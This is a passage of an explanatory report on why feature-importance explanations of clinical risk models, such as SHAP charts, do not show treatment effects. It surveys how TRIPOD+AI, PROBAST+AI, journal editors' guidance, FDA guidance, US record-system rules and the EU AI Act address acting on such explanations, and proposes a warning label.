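Another objection is that each decision seems to need its own model. A model for statins doesn't help with blood-pressure drugs, and neither model helps with a new drug. The Manchester team addresses this by estimating the effect of each risk factor once, then describing any treatment by how much it changes those factors. They must assume that two treatments with the same effect on, say, cholesterol prevent the same amount of disease through cholesterol.

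The HDL research shows how that can go wrong, since no single estimate of HDL's effect on risk would have been right for all the genetic variants that raise it. Such a model would also have predicted a benefit from torcetrapib unless the model's developers had included the drug's other effects, which they could only have learned about from a trial. The method is therefore safer for comparing established treatments than for predicting what a new one will do.

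These objections are a reason for caution, but they don't make an ordinary prediction model a better guide to treatment. A doctor who uses one to choose a treatment also relies on causal assumptions, without stating them. When developers can't defend the assumptions, they can offer the model for other purposes, such as planning care and giving patients psychological support, which van Geloven and colleagues suggest in their preprint.

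### Why the other features still have no causal meaning

Even a sound model of this kind supports causal conclusions only about the treatments it was built to compare. Boyer and colleagues weighted their data to make people on and off statins comparable, but the weights did not make smokers comparable with non-smokers, or people on blood-pressure drugs comparable with people not taking them. Smoking and blood-pressure treatment are in the model because they help predict disease, and interpreting their coefficients as causal effects would still be the Table 2 fallacy.

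The Manchester model can contain both predictive and causal information about a single drug. Its ordinary part may treat a patient's current use of blood-pressure drugs as a sign of health problems that the records don't show. A SHAP chart of that part could therefore show the drugs raising the patient's predicted risk, while the causal part correctly predicts that starting them would lower the patient's risk.

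Extending the causal interpretation to every feature would require a separate set of adjustments for each one, or a method such as FADO, which can work poorly when confounders are missing.

For the 58-year-old woman with a high risk of kidney disease, developers could build a model that estimates her risk with and without a new blood-pressure drug. If the model also included insulin use, that feature would probably raise both estimates, because it would still be a sign of diabetes. The doctor could use the difference between the two estimates to decide whether to prescribe the blood-pressure drug, but not whether to stop her insulin.

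## What reporting guidelines, journals and regulators say about acting on explanations

A developer could print that limit on the model's label, so doctors know the estimates can inform the choice of a blood-pressure drug but not a decision about insulin. Most of the main guidelines and regulations for clinical prediction models don't require such a statement, though several call for information about how a model reaches its output. The clearest advice against acting on predictors comes from guidance for researchers who write journal articles.

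### Reporting and appraisal checklists

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out what researchers should report when they publish a prediction model. Their checklist has 27 items with 52 parts, and it replaced a 2015 version that focused on regression. They expect doctors to use these models for decisions such as whether to start treatment or recommend lifestyle changes. The items closest to that use are these:

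| Item | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| 3b | The model's target population, users and intended purpose in the care pathway |
| 6c | "any treatments received, and how they were handled" |
| 9a | How they chose the initial predictors |
| 25 | "an overall interpretation of the main results" |
| 26 | Limitations, and how these affect bias, uncertainty and use elsewhere |

None of the 52 parts mentions feature importance or causal interpretation, so a paper could cover every part and still advise doctors to intervene on the three features with the highest importance scores.

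Van Geloven and colleagues complain that reporting guidelines don't cover how predictions should support treatment decisions. Item 3b partly covers this, but a developer could satisfy it by writing that a model "supports decisions about statins". The reader would still not know whether a risk of 9.7% applies if the patient never takes a statin or if doctors go on prescribing as before. Van Geloven and colleagues propose that TRIPOD also require a description of the risk estimand, meaning the exact risk the model estimates, including how it accounts for past, current and future treatment. They want the same addition to PROBAST, a tool for judging the quality of prediction models.

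The current version of that tool, *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), contains 34 questions about how researchers developed and tested a model. None concerns explanations, treatment effects or causes. "Bias" here means a systematic error in the model's estimated predictive performance. The simulated kidney model could score well because its developers had plenty of data and measured its accuracy correctly.

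Two parts of PROBAST+AI might have revealed problems in the earlier cases. Assessors check whether the predictors would be available when a doctor uses the model. JoRisk might fail this check if its developers counted statins that doctors prescribed after a heart attack. Assessors also rate how well the data match their intended use of the model. Someone who planned to use the pneumonia model to choose patients for home treatment should have noticed that every patient in the data was in a hospital.

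But an assessor who wanted the kidney model only for diagnosing hospital patients would have no reason to object. The rating wouldn't apply if a doctor later used the model's SHAP chart to choose a treatment.

Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, propose three checks on a model's explanations. Developers would confirm that the explanations make clinical sense, test whether the feature ranking stays stable when they repeat the analysis on resampled data, and assess whether the top features are causally plausible. They also state that SHAP explanations "should not be interpreted as evidence of causal effects." They incorrectly write that items 12e and 14 of TRIPOD+AI require transparent explanations. Those items cover performance measures and fairness.

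The plausibility check could give false reassurance. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their advice with a model that predicts *E. coli* infection in intensive care. Its top features were gender, age, sepsis, sedative use and potassium. Sedative use is a plausible predictor because heavily sedated patients often have urinary catheters, which can let bacteria in. But if that explains the association, reducing sedation while leaving the catheter in place might not prevent any infections. Sepsis is also plausible, but it may be a consequence of the infection. Insulin would probably pass the same check in the simulated kidney model.

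### Guidance for journal authors

Journal editors have addressed the mistake more directly. *Development and Reporting of Prediction Models* (Leisman, Harhay and colleagues, 2020), which gives advice on behalf of editors at 31 respiratory, sleep and critical care journals, describes prediction modeling as "distinct from causal inference". Its supplement discusses the pitfalls of labeling predictors "modifiable risk factors". This is close to a warning against choosing treatments from a feature ranking, although readers could easily miss it in the supplement.

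A companion document, *Control of Confounding and Reporting of Results in Causal Inference Studies* (2019), covers studies that aim to estimate an effect. Lederer, Bell and colleagues advise authors to choose confounders using knowledge of the causes involved rather than statistical significance. They also caution against presenting the coefficients of the other variables as effects, a mistake known as the Table 2 fallacy.

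Romo, Barcellini and colleagues (2025), in *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature*, recommend the second document and give a rule for prediction studies: "Intervening on the predictors cannot be recommended". They say this because the predictors may not be causes. But journals are not obliged to enforce a recommendation in a review article.

In the review of 40 tuberculosis studies mentioned earlier, a journal editor who checked only the methods would miss most of the places where authors mixed prediction with causation. Only 6 of the studies clearly set out to estimate an effect, but 20 had discussion sections that treated the results as effects. Just two discussions kept to a predictive interpretation. Of the 15 predictive studies that gave their predictors a causal meaning, 14 also proposed interventions.

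The review can't show whether the editors' guidance works. It covers articles from 2018 to 2023, some published before the guidance, and Romo and colleagues did not compare journals that had endorsed the guidance with journals that had not.

### The cancer committee's criteria

In 2016, Kattan, Hess and colleagues presented the American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist of criteria for endorsing models that predict an individual patient's outcome. Under item 12, developers may include treatments as predictors or leave them out.

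*From algorithms to action*, a commentary on these criteria, argues that a model of either kind could meet all of them and still harm patients. Its example is a model that predicts survival in advanced lung cancer from how fast the tumor is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so a doctor might decide they won't live long enough to benefit from radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients would lose the most by not getting it.

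A hypothetical example shows why testing the model's accuracy might not reveal the harm. Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumors and 100 have slow-growing ones. At first, everyone receives radiotherapy. Then doctors start using the model and withhold radiotherapy from the patients with fast-growing tumors.

| | Fast-growing tumors: alive after a year | Slow-growing tumors: alive after a year | AUC of the model |
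|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone receives radiotherapy | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Doctors withhold it from patients with fast-growing tumors | 15 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.70 |

Fifteen more patients die within the year, and the AUC rises because the patients with the worst predictions now do even worse. According to the commentary, the model would remain accurate after doctors began to use it. In this example, its ranking does remain accurate, but its calibration does not, since it predicted that 30% of the first group would survive and only 15% did. A careful analyst would notice the gap but might respond by lowering the predicted survival rate, which would make radiotherapy seem even less worthwhile.

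A feature importance chart would make the mistake more tempting. Fast tumor growth would have the longest bar toward early death, even though fast growth is a reason to give radiotherapy.

The commentary recommends randomizing groups of clinicians to work with or without the model, or building models that predict the outcome under each treatment. The committee could also amend item 12 to require developers who leave treatment out to state that their model doesn't show who benefits from treatment.

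### The FDA's test of independent review

In 2016, the US Congress exempted some software for doctors from regulation as a medical device, partly on the condition that doctors can check its reasoning. To qualify, the software must not analyze medical images or signals such as a heart recording. It must work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations and not rely primarily on them.

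The Food and Drug Administration interprets these conditions in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version dates from January 29, 2026, and is not legally binding. For the last condition, the agency recommends that developers provide

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients;
- the inputs, their relevance and the data quality they require;
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation;
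- relevant information about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values.

Feature importance isn't on this list. A SHAP chart could still help, because the FDA considers it useful for doctors to understand "how the logic was applied for the patient." But the chart doesn't describe the patients in the training data or how well the model performed in tests, so a list of influential features probably isn't enough to meet the condition. It isn't necessary either, since developers may use other approaches.

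In its guidance, the agency expects recommendations to be based on inputs that do not "omit material information". This might help with the insulin problem, because a kidney model with no field for diabetes arguably does not meet that standard. However, the agency's recommendations on independent review do not include stating which inputs are causes.

The condition also addresses a different FDA concern, automation bias, in which people rely too much on a computer's suggestion. A doctor who reads the chart and stops the patient's insulin isn't following a suggestion, because the software never recommended stopping it. She has reviewed the basis of the prediction and used her own judgment, as the law intends. Her mistake is to assume that because insulin contributed to the prediction, stopping it will help the patient.

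Many risk models may fall outside the FDA's oversight. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules for software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood marker, if the software meets the other conditions. A model like JoRisk might so reach American doctors without FDA review, with a statin at the top of its chart. The agency would still regulate software that predicts cardiovascular events in the next 24 hours or warns of low oxygen during surgery, because it thinks doctors are unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation.

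### What US record systems must disclose

Electronic record systems are covered by separate rules. The US government's health technology office, ONC (2024), published a rule in January 2024 that sets requirements for "decision support interventions" in the record systems it certifies. Certified systems support care at more than 96% of American hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

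Developers who supply a predictive tool as part of a certified system must disclose its "source attributes", a list often called a model card. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) confirms that this requirement applies to AI-based tools. The requirement doesn't cover a model that a hospital builds for itself.

The attributes include the tool's intended use, its inputs, known risks and limitations, and uses that the developer cautions against. The last field would suit a warning that doctors shouldn't choose treatments from the feature ranking. The rule doesn't specifically require this warning, so a developer can complete the field with a different one, such as a caution against using the model for children.

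The field may soon disappear. In December 2025, the office, now called ASTP/ONC, proposed in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* to "fully remove" the model card requirements. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* attributes the proposal to a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The change was still a proposal in August 2026. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* advises developers to keep their existing disclosures until a final rule appears.

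The first reason is partly convincing, because a model card can't correct a misreading if doctors never open it. But that is also a reason to move the most important warning from the model card to the screen where the doctor sees the chart.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in certain decisions about them, and of the main elements of those decisions. The organization that used the system must provide the explanation. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

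The right covers fewer medical systems than it might seem to. It applies only to high-risk systems on a list in the Act's Annex III, which includes

- triage of emergency patients;
- decisions by public authorities about who is eligible for healthcare services;
- risk assessment and pricing in health and life insurance.

Most software that predicts or diagnoses disease isn't on that list. If it counts as high-risk, it usually does so as a medical device, which the Act covers in a different annex. So a patient whose doctor used the kidney model would generally have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

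A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for Annex III systems and to August 2, 2028, for products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86's starting date is less clear because the article is in a different chapter from those duties. But the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, so patients probably can't count on it before December 2027.

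In the insurance case, a truthful explanation could do harm. Suppose an insurer uses a model like JoRisk to set premiums, and a customer asks why hers went up. The insurer correctly replies that her statin prescription was one of the main reasons. If she stops taking the statin, her premium may fall while her risk of a heart attack rises. Article 86 doesn't require the insurer to tell her that the prescription is only a sign of risk.

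### Adding the limits to the explanation

The documents compare as follows on whether they tell people not to choose treatments from feature importance.

| Document | Closest provision | Warning against acting on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Intended purpose, treatments received, interpretation | None in the checklist |
| PROBAST+AI | Match between the data and the intended use | None in the questions |
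| Journal editors' guidance | Separation of prediction from causal inference | Yes, in its discussion of "modifiable risk factors" |
| Cancer committee's criteria | Treatments may be in the model or not | None in that item |
| FDA guidance | Independent review of the basis | None in its recommendations on that review |
| US rules for record systems | Uses the developer cautions against | Possible, but not required |
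| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Main elements of the decision | None |

The gap matters most for the last three, because developers may respond by showing people more explanations. A company that adds a SHAP chart to help satisfy the FDA's condition gives doctors a ranked list of features, some of which look like things they could treat. The ranking may seem more authoritative when the chart looks like good evidence of transparency.

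Explanations are still worth requiring. Experts found the asthma problem because they could see how the pneumonia model used the feature, and patients have good reasons to want to know why they were refused care. Regulators could also require developers to state, next to the explanation, what it can't support. For the kidney model, the statement might read as follows.

> An illustrative label, not taken from any regulation, could read: "This chart shows which entries in the patient's record raised or lowered the predicted risk. It does not show what would happen if you changed them, so a treatment's place in the chart is not a reason to start, stop or adjust it. For example, insulin use raises the predicted risk because it is a sign of diabetes, not because insulin is known to harm the kidneys."

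The second sentence is a general warning of the kind that partly worked in the salary experiment. The third names a specific feature that readers should doubt, which that warning did not do. Developers could draft such examples without a full causal diagram, because drugs and test orders are easy to find in a list of inputs and usually reflect a clinician's earlier decision.

Naming one feature could also lead readers to trust the others too much. A doctor might conclude that hypertension and smoking have been checked, and that smoking matters less because its bar is shorter. Developers should test the label on clinicians before relying on it. The FDA notes that some companies may need usability tests to show that doctors can review the basis of a recommendation. Such a test could include the woman on insulin and record how many doctors would change her treatment after seeing the chart, with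 and without the label.
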